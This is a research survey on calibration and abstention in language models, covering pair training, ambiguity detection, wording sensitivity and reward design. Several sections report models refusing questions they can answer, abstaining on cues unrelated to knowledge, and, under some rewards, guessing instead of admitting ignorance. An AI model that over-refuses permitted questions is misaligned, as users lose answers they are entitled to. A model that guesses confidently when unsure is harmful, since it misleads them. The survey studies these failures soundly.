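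Terven and colleagues provide newer evidence on why calibration fails when ranking doesn't. Like Kadavath and colleagues, they trained a separate component, but theirs scores a particular answer rather than the question. They took four answers from Qwen3-14B for each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, labelled each right or wrong, and trained a copy of the model with a small set of added weights to predict the label. Then they adjusted its probabilities on 500 other TriviaQA questions.

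On new TriviaQA questions, this selector showed 30.9% of the answers with an error rate of 14.5%, averaged over two thresholds. The original model's judgement of its answers, adjusted in the same way, showed 20.2% with an error rate of 23.0%. Readjusting that judgement with all the training labels didn't close the gap, so the selector had learned something new about which answers were reliable.

On NQ-Open, a set of Google queries, the selector still ranked answers better than the original model did (AUROC 0.787 versus 0.648). But its probabilities were too high. When it showed only answers it rated above 65%, just 54% of them were right. When the threshold was 85%, 66% were right. Under the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues used, the selector scored slightly worse than a system that always abstains.

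Part of that shortfall came from the grading, which required an exact match with a listed answer. A reviewer found that 19 of the NQ-Open answers marked wrong were correct. Correcting the reviewed labels raised the average score from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show that the selector does better or worse than always abstaining.

The trivia head of Kadavath and colleagues was mostly underconfident on new tasks, while the selector was overconfident. A developer who moves either one to a new task therefore can't correct it with a general rule such as lowering every probability by ten points. The developer needs labelled examples from the new task, though far fewer than for training, because the ranking is often already usable.

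The gain from training can also disappear on a new task. *You Only Pass Once (2026)* trained a small classifier on the internal vectors of a frozen 7-billion-parameter model, with "cannot answer" as a third option beside two possible answers. In these tests the uncertainty comes from missing information in the prompt, not from gaps in the model's knowledge. On the HellaSwag dataset, the classifier was right 72.6% of the time after training on a different dataset, αNLI, but only 68.2% of the time after training on another, MuSiQue. The second result was worse than the 70.2% the untrained model reached when the prompt offered it the same three options.

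## Can the model tell a disputed question from one it does not know?

Suppose a model gives "yes" and "no" a 50% probability each on two questions, "Is a hot dog a sandwich?" and "Is the 2,506th digit of π even?" If people split evenly on the hot dog, 50/50 describes their replies accurately and the model has nothing left to learn. The digit is either even or odd, and the model gives 50/50 only because it hasn't learned which. Statisticians call the uncertainty about the hot dog aleatoric, because it comes from variation in the replies, and the uncertainty about the digit epistemic, because it comes from a gap in what the model knows.

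The model can be perfectly calibrated both on disputed questions and on questions whose answers it does not know. About half of the replies to evenly disputed yes-or-no questions are "yes", and so are about half of the correct replies to yes-or-no questions about digits of π. If each question appears once with one reply, nothing in the training data distinguishes the two kinds of question.

Two independent replies to each question distinguish disputed questions from ones the model does not know. Two people asked about the hot dog both say "yes" 25% of the time (0.5 × 0.5). Two people who look up a digit always agree, so both say "yes" for half of the digits.

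| | Both "yes" | One of each | Both "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly disputed questions | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Settled questions the model can't answer | 50% | 0% | 50% |

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A model predicts a 50% chance that an X-ray shows a bone that needs a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, or the model may be unable to tell clear positives from clear negatives. Independent opinions from two doctors on each scan would show which is the case.

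The number of matching pairs also measures the size of the gap. Let s be the share of people who would say "yes" to a question. Among questions that the model treats alike, the probability that one reply is "yes" is the average of s, and the probability that two replies to the same question are both "yes" is the average of s². The second probability minus the square of the first is the variance of s, which is zero for the disputed questions (0.25 − 0.25) and 0.25 for the digits (0.5 − 0.25).

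### Training a model to cheat

*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow et al., 2024) turns this into a training method. Each example contains a question and two independent replies, and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy on both replies. A language model learns to predict the first reply from the question, and the second from the question and the first reply. The paper compares this to a student peeking at a neighbour's answers. If the model has already learned how people reply to the question, seeing the first reply doesn't help it predict the second, so the amount it relies on the first reply measures how much it has not learned.

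After training, a developer can measure this with a single reply. The model scores the reply once as the first of a pair, giving a probability p₁, and again as the second after seeing the same reply, giving p₂. The estimated squared error of p₁ is

V = p₁(p₂ − p₁).

For the hot dog, V is 0.5 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0. For the digit, seeing "yes" settles the answer, so V is 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25. This is correct because the true probability is either 0 or 1, so an estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25.

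The ratio C = p₁/p₂ can be used to decide when a model should abstain. It is 1 for the hot dog and 0.5 for the digit. Johnson and colleagues prove that, among the replies a model gives when it does not abstain, the share that the people in the data would never give is at most 1 minus the average of C. For the digit, this limit is 50%, which is exactly how often a guess is wrong. A developer who can accept up to 5% of replies being of this kind can have the model abstain whenever C is below 0.95.

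These results depend on second-order calibration. A model has this property if each probability equals the average true share among the questions the model treats alike, and if its reported variances and covariances match how those shares vary. Johnson and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs. Second-order calibration also gives confidence intervals: if V is 0.001, the true share lies within √(0.001/0.05), or about 14 percentage points, of the model's probability for at least 95% of such questions.

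The proofs assume that the two replies are independent draws for the same question and that the model is calibrated on pairs. Training encourages this calibration but doesn't guarantee it. For yes/no questions, Johnson and colleagues also prove a guarantee that holds even if the model is badly calibrated, provided the developer collects new pairs, measures how far off V is and widens the intervals to match. This guarantee applies to a randomly chosen question, not to each question individually.

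The limit on bad replies also covers only replies that people don't give. If one person in ten believes that Argentina won the first World Cup, "Argentina" doesn't count against the limit, even though it is wrong. Pair training measures how well a model predicts the replies in its source, including the mistaken ones.

### How well does the amount of cheating measure ignorance?

Johnson and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10H, the photographs with about 50 human labels each. Their networks predicted two random annotators' labels together. The comparison networks trained on the same two labels as separate examples, which is the usual form of conflicting targets. The table compares each method's estimate of its squared error with the actual squared error, both summed over the categories. In the harder version, they added categories to make the labels more random and scrambled the middle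 of each picture.

| Method | Estimated error | Actual error | Harder version: estimated | Harder version: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting all spread as ignorance | 0.142 | 0.065 | 0.682 | 0.161 |
| Variation among eight networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Pairs, network designed for uncertainty | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |

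Reading annotators' disagreement as the model's ignorance (top row) overstates the error by a factor of 2.2 on the original pictures and 4.2 on the harder ones. The group of eight networks understates its error, which nearly tripled on the harder pictures while the estimate stayed at 0.014 because the networks' predictions still agreed. Pair training's estimates came much closer to the actual error, and the standard network's accuracy hardly changed (93.6% with pairs, 93.9% without). Some networks trained this way overfitted the small dataset and produced negative variances, which are impossible, so the researchers added a penalty against them.

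In a second experiment, which used text, a transformer with 19 million parameters learned to reply to requests about digits of π with randomly chosen true statements, such as the digit's name, its spelling or whether it is even. Early digits appeared more often in training, so the model learned those but not the later ones.

The model had learned that the 236th digit is eight, but it gave the sentence "That's eight" a probability of 5.7% because many other true sentences were possible. Seeing the sentence first barely changed that probability, and C was about 1. For the 2,506th digit, which the model hadn't learned, C was 0.53 for "That's an even number" and 0.09 for a reply that spelled out "seven", close to the chances of guessing a digit's parity and its value. C separated the known digit from the unknown one, whereas a cutoff on the sentence's probability would have treated the known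 digit as doubtful.

Across the first 3,000 digits, the share of false statements was usually slightly below 1 − C, as the theory predicts. Filtering by C gave false-statement rates similar to or lower than filtering by probability or by agreement among samples. But C sometimes exceeded 1, which can't happen in a calibrated model, and for some malformed sentences it was above 10,000. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend rejecting replies whose C is far above or below 1.

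The last test involved actions. A model with 85 million parameters imitated experts who crossed a frozen lake and always knew where the ice was unsafe. The model could see the unsafe patch only half the time. When it couldn't, plain imitation would have led it to cross at random. With a cutoff of 0.05 on the distance between C and 1, it instead rejected paths across the lake and walked around. When the patch was visible, it occasionally rejected safe paths, a mild form of over-refusal.

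### What separate copies and soft labels leave out

Conflicting targets don't teach a model to tell a disputed question from one it doesn't know if they are separate training examples. Their expected loss, like that of a soft label, depends only on the average share of each target. If a model can't tell a set of questions apart, it learns to predict 50/50 whether every question has a 50/50 label or half are labeled 100% "yes" and half 100% "no". To learn the difference, it has to see two replies to the same question within one example.

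A soft label based on many votes contains the missing information, since a developer can use it to calculate how often two voters would agree. With few votes, this calculation is wrong. Suppose two people vote on each hot-dog question. Squaring the vote shares gives a 37.5% chance that both replies are "yes", when the true figure is 25%. The estimate is too high because squaring also pairs each vote with itself, and this makes the model appear not to have learned something it has learned.

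*Do You Understand Epistemic Uncertainty?* (Foglia, Bobbia and colleagues, 2025) extends pair training to predicting numbers. It proves that in the extreme case, where the same label serves as both halves of every pair, the method measures only total uncertainty. The hot-dog replies would then always match, just like the digit replies. Two web pages that copied the same sentence would cause the same problem, so anyone taking pairs from pretraining text would need to check that the sources are independent.

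Ahdritz and colleagues extend the theory from two labels per question to any number. Two give the average and variance of the true shares, and more show the shape of their distribution. Their method also works on a model that is already trained. A developer groups questions with the same predicted probability, collects several labels for each question and records how often each combination occurs. By their formula, about 1,000 yes/no pairs per group are enough to estimate these frequencies to within 0.1 on their distance measure, with 95% probability. They tested the approach on images.

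Pairs would also show how reliable a learned abstention rate is. Suppose a model can't tell questions it answers correctly 90% of the time from questions it answers correctly 30% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. If the mixing ratio is 1 − p, where p is the model's accuracy on a question, abstentions make up 10% of the targets for the easier questions and 70% for the harder ones, so the model learns to abstain on 40% of both. Two independently drawn targets for the same question are both abstentions (0.01 + 0.49)/2 = 25% of the time, compared with 16% if every question had a ratio of 40%. The difference, 0.09, is the variance of the mixing ratio, which gives a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A model trained on pairs could therefore learn that the right rate for a given question is typically 30 points away from 40%.

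The source of the replies determines what the pairs measure. If a developer samples the replies from the model itself, as in the methods that train a model on its own accuracy, the pairs show how well the model can predict its own success. They can't show whether people disagree about the question, because that requires replies from different people.

### Why pretrained models are calibrated over meanings

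Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting tokens, not for the meaning of its answers. Nakkiran and colleagues explain why pretrained models' sampled answers are still well calibrated when different wordings of the same answer count as one.

Nakkiran and colleagues start their argument with a miscalibrated model. Suppose that when 70% of its samples agree on an answer, that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the combined probability of all wordings of that answer from 0.7 to 0.6 would reduce the model's loss by the KL divergence between the two distributions, 0.6 ln(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.02 per question. They prove that a model is calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this type would reduce its loss. They then assume, with only partial theoretical support, that pretraining finds the adjustments that are easy to learn.

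An adjustment is easy to learn if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to give each answer. For example, it has to estimate the probability that its reply will mean "Paris" before it chooses between "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". It doesn't need to determine whether Paris is correct.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, sampling 50 answers to each question in four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Pretrained models were well calibrated whether they answered in one word or a full sentence, and more accurate models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones.

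To test the proposed cause, the researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 models to predict each model's final answers from the question alone. Models whose answers were easy to predict were also well calibrated. But the test covered only 15 combinations of model and reply style, all on one set of maths problems. The hard-to-predict cases were the replies with step-by-step reasoning and the smallest model's full-sentence replies, so something else about those replies could explain their poorer calibration.

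In one family of models based on Mistral 7B, supervised fine-tuning left the models reasonably well calibrated, but direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one reply over another, made their calibration considerably worse. "I don't know" targets are normally added during supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so adding them needn't ruin calibration.

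Step-by-step reasoning made pretrained models underconfident on school maths problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but many samples reached a different one. A model that abstained whenever its samples disagreed would therefore refuse many problems it could solve by majority vote. Instruction-tuned models were more often overconfident, so under the same rule they would give too many wrong answers.

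Even perfect calibration over meanings doesn't distinguish a disputed question from one the model can't answer. If half of a model's samples mean "yes" and half mean "no", grouping them by meaning has ruled out wording as the cause of the split, but it could still arise because people disagree or because the model doesn't know the answer.

### When should a model abstain on a disputed question?

If a test accepts only one answer to each question, the distinction doesn't affect the score. An answer with a 50% chance of matching the key earns the same average score whatever the reason for the doubt, so Chow's rule needs only a calibrated probability. The distinction matters when the model can do more than answer or abstain. On a disputed question, a useful reply describes the disagreement. If the question is unclear, the model can ask what the user means, and if it lacks a fact, it can look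 the fact up or say that it doesn't know.

A developer who treats disagreement as ignorance trains the model to say "I don't know" about disputes it could describe accurately. They may also collect more data on those questions, although no amount will make people agree. Baan and colleagues recommend using the answer probabilities to represent the range of people's views and a separate component to predict the model's errors. Inoshita and Ueno's results on emotion labels illustrate why it is difficult to use one distribution for both. When they adjusted the model's temperature after training, calibration against the majority label and closeness to the annotators' votes moved in opposite directions.

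Common measures of uncertainty in language models don't distinguish well between disputed questions and questions the model doesn't know the answer to. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, found that these measures worked on questions with one clear answer but were nearly random on ambiguous ones. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that models looked too uncertain on questions with several valid answers, because different samples gave different correct answers. They looked too certain on unclear questions, because they picked one reading and answered it confidently. A model that used these scores to decide when to abstain would refuse some questions that have many good answers and answer some that needed clarification.

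One alternative is to look for ambiguity before the model answers. *From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) measures uncertainty about the meaning of a question such as "Who won the championship in 2024?" from its possible readings instead of its answers. This detected ambiguity better than comparing answers did, and it required far less generated text. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) adds a classifier for ambiguous questions to the usual uncertainty scores. The combination predicted errors better on both clear and ambiguous questions. It also helped with models that had already learned through fine-tuning to represent several plausible answers, so a separate ambiguity signal was still useful after that training.

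Johnson and colleagues expected pair training to work for fine-tuning large models, but no one appears to have published a test of this. The closest later work, *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), trains large models to reproduce distributions of replies. Its models had the best calibration in 9 of 15 comparisons. Instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models were worse calibrated than their pretrained versions in all 10 comparisons. These results concern ordinary calibration, which does not distinguish a disputed question (the hot dog) from one the model does not know the answer to (the digit).

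Disputed questions may also be the hardest for a large model to learn accurately. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (Zucchet, Lee and Linderman, 2026) shows that a more evenly spread distribution over next tokens takes more capacity and more training steps to learn, and is more affected by sampling noise. Pair training relies on small differences between p₁ and p₂, so these errors could make a dispute that the model has mostly learned look like one the model has not learned.

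## When do two targets turn into inconsistent behaviour?

Frequency matching makes a model's replies to the World Cup question vary from sample to sample. That variation is harmless, because anyone who samples enough replies can recover the 60/40 mix. Inconsistency is worse when the reply depends on how the question is worded. The model might always answer "Which country won the first football World Cup?" and always abstain on "Who were the first World Cup winners?", even though it is equally likely to be right on both.

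One reply per wording can't distinguish these cases. Suppose model A abstains 40% of the time on every wording, while model B always abstains on 40% of wordings and always answers the rest. If someone asks either model the question in two randomly chosen wordings, the replies will disagree about whether to answer 48% of the time (2 × 0.4 × 0.6). Repeating a single wording separates the models, because A still disagrees with itself 48% of the time and B never does. If q is the probability of abstaining on a given wording, the variance of the choice between answering and abstaining is

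average of q(1 − q) + variance of q between wordings.

This is 0.24 + 0 for A and 0 + 0.24 for B. Only the variance between wordings is a fault, provided the model is equally accurate on all of them.

A model can also say "I don't know" and then give the right answer when asked again. Sampling alone will produce some of these pairs. If a model's accuracy p is 0.6 and it abstains at rate 1 − p, 14% of pairs of replies will be an abstention followed by a correct answer (0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6). The pair is incoherent if the model states 95% confidence in its second reply, or if a small change to the prompt reliably turns the abstention into an answer.

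Greedy decoding removes the variation between samples but can exaggerate the effect of wording. If "Uruguay" is the only plausible answer, a rewording that moves the probability of abstaining from 0.49 to 0.51 changes the greedy reply from "Uruguay" to "I don't know". Greedy replies are therefore most sensitive to wording when the mix is near 50/50. In a 60/40 mix of "Uruguay" and "I don't know", the logit of "Uruguay" is 0.41 higher than that of "I don't know", compared with 2.2 higher in a 90/10 mix. A rewording that raises the logit of "I don't know" by 0.5 would change the greedy reply only in the 60/40 case.

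### Two biographies for one person

*Where Knowledge Collides* measures the effect of wording when both targets are facts. The researchers created biographies for 2,000 invented people and gave 1,000 of them a second biography with a different university or employer. Niels Cavalli, for example, went to the University of Ukopnwm in one biography and the University of Ohfgrgr in the other. They continued pretraining four models on these texts for 20 or 40 passes, then had each model complete a sentence about each person.

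On average, the models gave the two facts nearly equal probabilities. To check the effect of wording, the researchers recorded the most probable next token under each of five templates, so sampling did not affect the results. The table shows how often each of the two facts was the top prediction on at least one template, and how often an intervention inside the model changed its reply from one fact to the other.

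| Model | Both facts came first on some template | Intervention succeeded, invented people | Intervention succeeded, real subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48.6% | 96.0% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 68.6% | 91.5% | 57.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 64.7% | 99.4% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 66.1% | 83.9% | 48.3% |

For half to two-thirds of the people, which fact the model gave depended on the template. If every template had chosen between the facts by a fair coin flip, both would have come first at least once for 94% of people. The models therefore leaned towards one fact for many people, often too strongly for a change of template to reverse.

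Contradiction may not explain all of this sensitivity. On the same prompts, models trained on only one biography per person gave the fact in that biography an average probability of just 0.60 to 0.66. Evidently the models recalled the facts poorly with some templates even when the training data contained no conflicting fact.

To find where the uncertainty arises, the researchers used the logit lens, which turns the internal vector at each layer into next-token probabilities as if that layer were the last. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the versions trained with and without contradictions both became more certain until about layer 40. After that, the version trained without contradictions kept becoming more certain, while the other became less certain as probability moved to the competing fact. The other three models showed a similar pattern in their final layers. The logit lens is less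 reliable in early layers, so the earlier certainty may not have been about the fact. Even so, a monitor that read only the middle layers could miss the conflict.

JUICE, the intervention in the table, runs the model twice. The first run records the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that contribute most to the fact the researchers want. The second run amplifies those heads' contributions fivefold. Amplifying 30 heads per person changed the reply in 84% to 99% of cases for invented people.

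It worked in only 48% to 78% of cases for real subjects, which came from DynamicQA, a dataset that includes disputed facts and facts that change over time. The models had already seen many of these subjects in pretraining, in uncontrolled proportions, and fewer heads served only one of the competing facts. The researchers also compared the whole generated name for real subjects, but only the first token for invented people. The gap in the table may therefore overstate how much harder real conflicts are to change.

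The researchers found no set of attention heads that resolves contradictions in general. Patching only the heads that mattered for at least half of the people changed at most 52% of replies about invented people and 29% of those about real subjects. They suggest that separate parts of the network retrieve each fact, and that the stronger signal determines the reply.

Abstention may work differently, because the same reply is an alternative to the answer for every question. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* compared prompts that models refuse with closely matched prompts that they answer. The internal shift towards "I don't know" had much the same direction as the shift towards refusing a harmful request, with a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Signals specific to the reason for refusing became prominent mainly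 in the upper layers. If different kinds of refusal share a mechanism in this way, a phrase that makes a model more likely to refuse could cause abstentions on many unrelated questions, including ones the model can answer.

### How a cue splits the mix

Targets conflict only when they belong to the same input. Suppose half the copies of the World Cup question end with "Be honest", and the target is "I don't know" for 55% of those copies and 25% of the others. The overall mixing ratio is still 40%, but the training set now contains two different inputs, and frequency matching applies to each separately. A perfectly trained model will abstain with probability 0.55 when the question includes the phrase and 0.25 when it doesn't.

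Using the phrase to predict the target lowers the average loss from 0.673 to 0.625. This reduction of 0.048 is the mutual information between the phrase and the target, a measure of how well one predicts the other. Any cue that predicts the target lowers the loss, even if it has nothing to do with knowledge. Although the phrase and the target are only moderately correlated in the data, under greedy decoding the resulting model always abstains when the phrase is present and always answers when it is absent.

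If the phrase predicted the target perfectly, the model could reach zero loss using the phrase alone and would gain nothing by also learning which questions it gets wrong. This is a risk when a developer takes answers from one dataset and abstentions from another with different formatting. Krestnikov's models partly learned such a pattern when a single digit of a problem determined the error in its solution. Zhu and colleagues studied near-duplicate questions, which pose the opposite problem because their targets differ but the model has hardly any cue to tell them apart.

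*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* shows that abstention can depend entirely on a cue in the prompt. For short questions, the reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a reply in an unreadable format. In the main experiments, training with this reward raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on unanswerable maths problems from 5.5% to between 74% and 78%. But in a separate test, where only half the training prompts included the "I don't know" instruction, accuracy fell to zero when the prompt lacked it.

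The split probably came from how reinforcement learning finds good replies. A model must produce a refusal before the reward can reinforce it, and without the instruction it may almost never have done so. If the reward was the same for all prompts, the model learned to depend on the instruction even though the two halves of the training set didn't conflict. Supervised fine-tuning with "I don't know" targets in both halves might have avoided the split. The researchers recommend keeping the instruction in the system prompt, which works only if every deployment includes it.

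### Adding a cue on purpose

*Refusal Tokens* introduced markers in 2024 that are a deliberate cue of this kind. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on ordinary chats, along with about 10,000 refusals and about 1,000 contrast examples. The contrast examples resemble requests the model should refuse, but their targets are ordinary answers. The refusals covered five kinds of request, including unsafe ones and ones with missing information, so most were unrelated to gaps in factual knowledge.

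In a test with 1,379 prompts, the model normally refused 13% of those it should have answered. When the researchers lowered the refusal marker's probability threshold to 0.1, without retraining, the model refused 23% of these prompts. It also refused more of the prompts it should have refused. Separate markers for each kind of refusal gave finer control. Lowering the threshold for only two kinds raised correct refusals from 85% to 90% for one and from 86% to 94% for the other, while wrongful refusals rose only from 11.6% to 11.9%.

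The marker also made repeated samples more consistent. When the researchers drew five replies to each prompt, all five were refusals or all five were answers for 87% of prompts with the marker and 81% without it. If the model had refused each prompt at random 40% of the time, all five would have agreed on only about 9% of prompts (0.4⁵ + 0.6⁵). The prompt therefore determined whether the model refused in most cases, as one would expect when each training prompt has a single target.

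The model answered in 3% of replies that followed a refusal marker and refused in 14% of those that followed a response marker. Many of the answers after a refusal marker began with a disclaimer. For example, when asked for its personal opinion on climate change, the model wrote that it had none and then described the scientific consensus.

A model can also apply a cue too broadly. When the researchers trained a model to refuse only questions that were about recent events or had an unclear date, its refusal rate on ordinary TriviaQA questions rose from about zero to 15%. Adding one answerable question with a date for every refusal prevented the rise. These examples presumably taught the model that a date alone wasn't a reason to refuse. The same approach could work for a stray phrase such as "Be honest" if the developer included it equally often with both targets.

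### How much does wording change abstention?

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on reworded questions with deterministic decoding. On SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, they graded each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The last column of the table shows how often a question received more than one grade across its wordings. The abstention rates come from a smaller sample of the same questions.

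| Model | Correct on original wording | Not attempted | More than one grade across wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.4% | 97.2% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.5% | 56.7% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 3.0% | 49.0% | 35.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.1% | 51.3% | 39.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 53.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.3% | 10.6% | 29.7% |

The two most consistent models abstained on over 95% of questions, so a consistency score means little without the abstention rate. Average accuracy hides changes in the grades of individual questions. GPT-4.1's accuracy was 38.3% on the original wordings and 38.4% using each question's most common grade across wordings, yet nearly 30% of its questions received different grades.

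A model's grade on a question can change because the model switches between answering and not answering, or because its answer switches between right and wrong. Weak models must mostly switch between a wrong answer and no attempt. Qwen3 1.7B, for example, was correct on only about 1% of questions but received more than one grade on 47.2% of them. GPT-4.1 attempted nearly 90% of the questions, so many of its changes could have been between right and wrong answers. Human checkers judged 92% to 98% of a sample of the rewordings to be equivalent, so some rewordings may also have changed the meaning slightly.

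Faghih and colleagues also had models write several paraphrases of a question before answering it. They report improved performance for six of seven models, but some of those models mostly just abstained less and gave more wrong answers. Qwen3 8B's abstentions fell from 49.0% to 19.7%, while its correct answers rose from 2.7% to 4.0% and its wrong answers from 48.3% to 76.3%. GPT-4o abstained more. A model's willingness to answer can therefore change a lot with little change in its knowledge.

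Offering an extra option has a similarly large effect on logic puzzles. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on conclusions that were all either true or false. When the prompt offered "Unknown" as well, the models chose it 34.5% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 points. The extra option made little difference on four-option multiple-choice questions.

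When the researchers removed the "Unknown" option and asked again, the models were right on about 66% of the puzzles where they had chosen it. Guessing would give 50%, so this is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than the 66% suggests. If the models either knew the answer or guessed, they knew about a third of these answers. Accuracy across all the puzzles was 79% without the option, so the models did abstain more often on the harder ones.

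The abstentions were stable when the prompt stayed the same. In three new runs with "Unknown" still available, the models chose it every time on 66.1% of the puzzles where they had chosen it before. If every puzzle in a test had the same chance of an abstention, the figure would have been 8.2%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 2 increased abstentions by at most 7.4 points. These models are closer to model B than to model A, and most of their inconsistency appears when the prompt changes.

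Some of these replies may be logical mistakes rather than admissions of ignorance. In the original datasets, "Unknown" is the correct label for a conclusion that the given facts don't settle, so a model may choose it after wrongly inferring that the facts leave the conclusion open. When the researchers asked the models to explain their choice, 95% to 100% of the explanations were that the puzzle had no answer, which fits this reading.

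The wording of the abstention option can also affect how often a model abstains. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a small Qwen model that reads images abstained on 85% of very foggy pictures when the option was "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide", but on 53% when it was "I don't know". Two other models showed no such drop. Prompts can also have opposite effects on abstention in different models. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* reports that a confident earlier reply in the conversation lowered Gemma's abstention rate by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. An insistent user barely changed Gemma's rate but greatly raised gpt-oss's.

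### A different rate or different questions?

A prompt can change how often a model abstains without making it incoherent. "Answer only if you are certain" should make the model abstain more often, ideally on the questions it is most likely to get wrong among those it would otherwise have answered. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measure how well refusals track errors in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* Their Refusal Index is the rank correlation between a model's probability of refusing a question and its probability of getting it wrong. To estimate it, they let the model answer or refuse each question, then repeat the refused questions with a prompt that requires an answer.

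They gave five models four system prompts that encouraged different amounts of caution on SimpleQA. Across the prompts, the standard deviation of the refusal rate was 39% of its mean, compared with 9% for the Refusal Index. The prompts therefore changed how often the models refused much more than how well their refusals matched their errors. The index was still far from perfect, averaging 0.48 across five models on questions drawn from Wikipedia.

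A model can have a stable index and still refuse different questions under each prompt. If two questions are equally difficult, it could refuse one under one prompt and the other under another without affecting the correlation. Similarly, GPT-4.1's accuracy stayed level while its individual grades changed. Moon found that no fixed estimate of accuracy could explain the models' decisions on an average of 13.5% of questions. But the different thresholds in the prompts might have changed the models' estimates, and some of the reversals could be due to random variation in the decisions.

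That random variation can be large when models respond to harmful requests. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 8B switched between refusing and complying on 5.1% of prompts at temperature 0 and 23.6% at temperature 1. In a test that rewords questions and samples each version once at temperature 1, changes of this size could easily look like an effect of wording.

### Are conflicting targets the cause?

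No published experiment appears to isolate conflicting targets as the cause of inconsistent abstention. *Where Knowledge Collides* has a comparison group without contradictions, but both of the paper's conflicting targets are facts. The study of the "Unknown" option offers indirect evidence about abstention. In OLMo 3 7B, adding the option raised the probability of "Unknown" most in the version with supervised instruction tuning, less in the pretrained model and least in a version trained only with reinforcement learning. The instruction-tuned versions of the smaller Gemma 4 models also abstained more than the pretrained ones, but the difference nearly disappeared in the largest models.

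The researchers suspect that instruction tuning uses the same abstention target for problems that have no answer and for problems that are just too hard. A model could then learn how to word an abstention without learning when to abstain. They didn't vary those targets, so other parts of instruction tuning could be responsible.

A direct test would fine-tune three copies of one model on the same questions, with the same total number of "I don't know" targets. The first copy would see both targets for every question. The second would see only one target per question, chosen at random. The third would see both targets, with a phrase in the prompt that indicates which one follows. Researchers would then ask each question in several wordings, with and without the phrase, and sample many replies to each version. Frequency matching predicts that replies would vary mainly between samples for the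 first copy, between questions for the second, and with the presence of the phrase for the third.

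## When does training end in always answering or always abstaining?

Fine-tuning on a 60/40 mix of targets has its lowest loss when the model gives the same 60/40 mix of replies. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes the expected reward, Σ q_k r_k, where q_k is the probability of reply k and r_k is its average reward. This sum is linear in the probabilities, so each percentage point moved from a worse reply to a better one raises it by the same amount. The maximum therefore puts all the probability on the best reply.

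If a right answer scores 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, answering a question earns 2p − 1 points on average, where p is the model's accuracy on that question. By Chow's rule, the best policy is to always abstain when p is below 0.5 and always answer when it is above 0.5. A model that learned this policy would still answer some questions and abstain on others. In mode collapse, the model instead answers every question or abstains on every question, whatever its accuracy on each.

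### What a penalty for leaving the starting model changes

Developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence between the new probabilities and the old ones. If we treat answering as one action with probability a, and a₀ is its probability at the start, the objective is

a(2p − 1) − β KL(a ‖ a₀).

Setting its slope to zero gives

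ln(a / (1 − a)) = ln(a₀ / (1 − a₀)) + (2p − 1)/β.

The left side is the log-odds of answering. With equal odds at the start, an own accuracy of 0.7 and a β of 0.1, it is 0 + 0.4/0.1 = 4, so the model answers 98% of the time. It answers 88% of the time at an own accuracy of 0.6, half the time at 0.5, and 2% of the time at 0.3. With the penalty, the answering rate rises steeply with accuracy instead of switching suddenly from never to always. Real penalties are often weaker, and at a β of 0.01, an own accuracy of 0.52 is enough for the model to answer 98% of the time.

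The outcome also depends on the model's starting odds of answering. A model that begins by answering 99% of the time has log-odds of 4.6. If β is 0.1 and the model's own accuracy is 0.3, its best policy under the penalty is to answer 65% of the time, even though most of those answers will be wrong.

These figures treat answering as one action, which assumes that training can't change which answer the model gives. Training can change the answer to a training question, because the right answer gets the highest reward. If the model starts with a 50% probability of abstaining, 35% of giving the right answer and 15% of giving a wrong one, the optimum at a β of 0.1 gives the right answer over 99.9% of the time. The assumption is more realistic for new questions, where the model can't have learned the answer from the reward.

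### Always answering

If a right answer earns 1 point and everything else earns zero, an abstention never earns more than a guess. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward on Natural Questions. Abstentions soon fell to zero. Right answers rose from 38.7% of questions to 56.3%, and the model answered the rest incorrectly.

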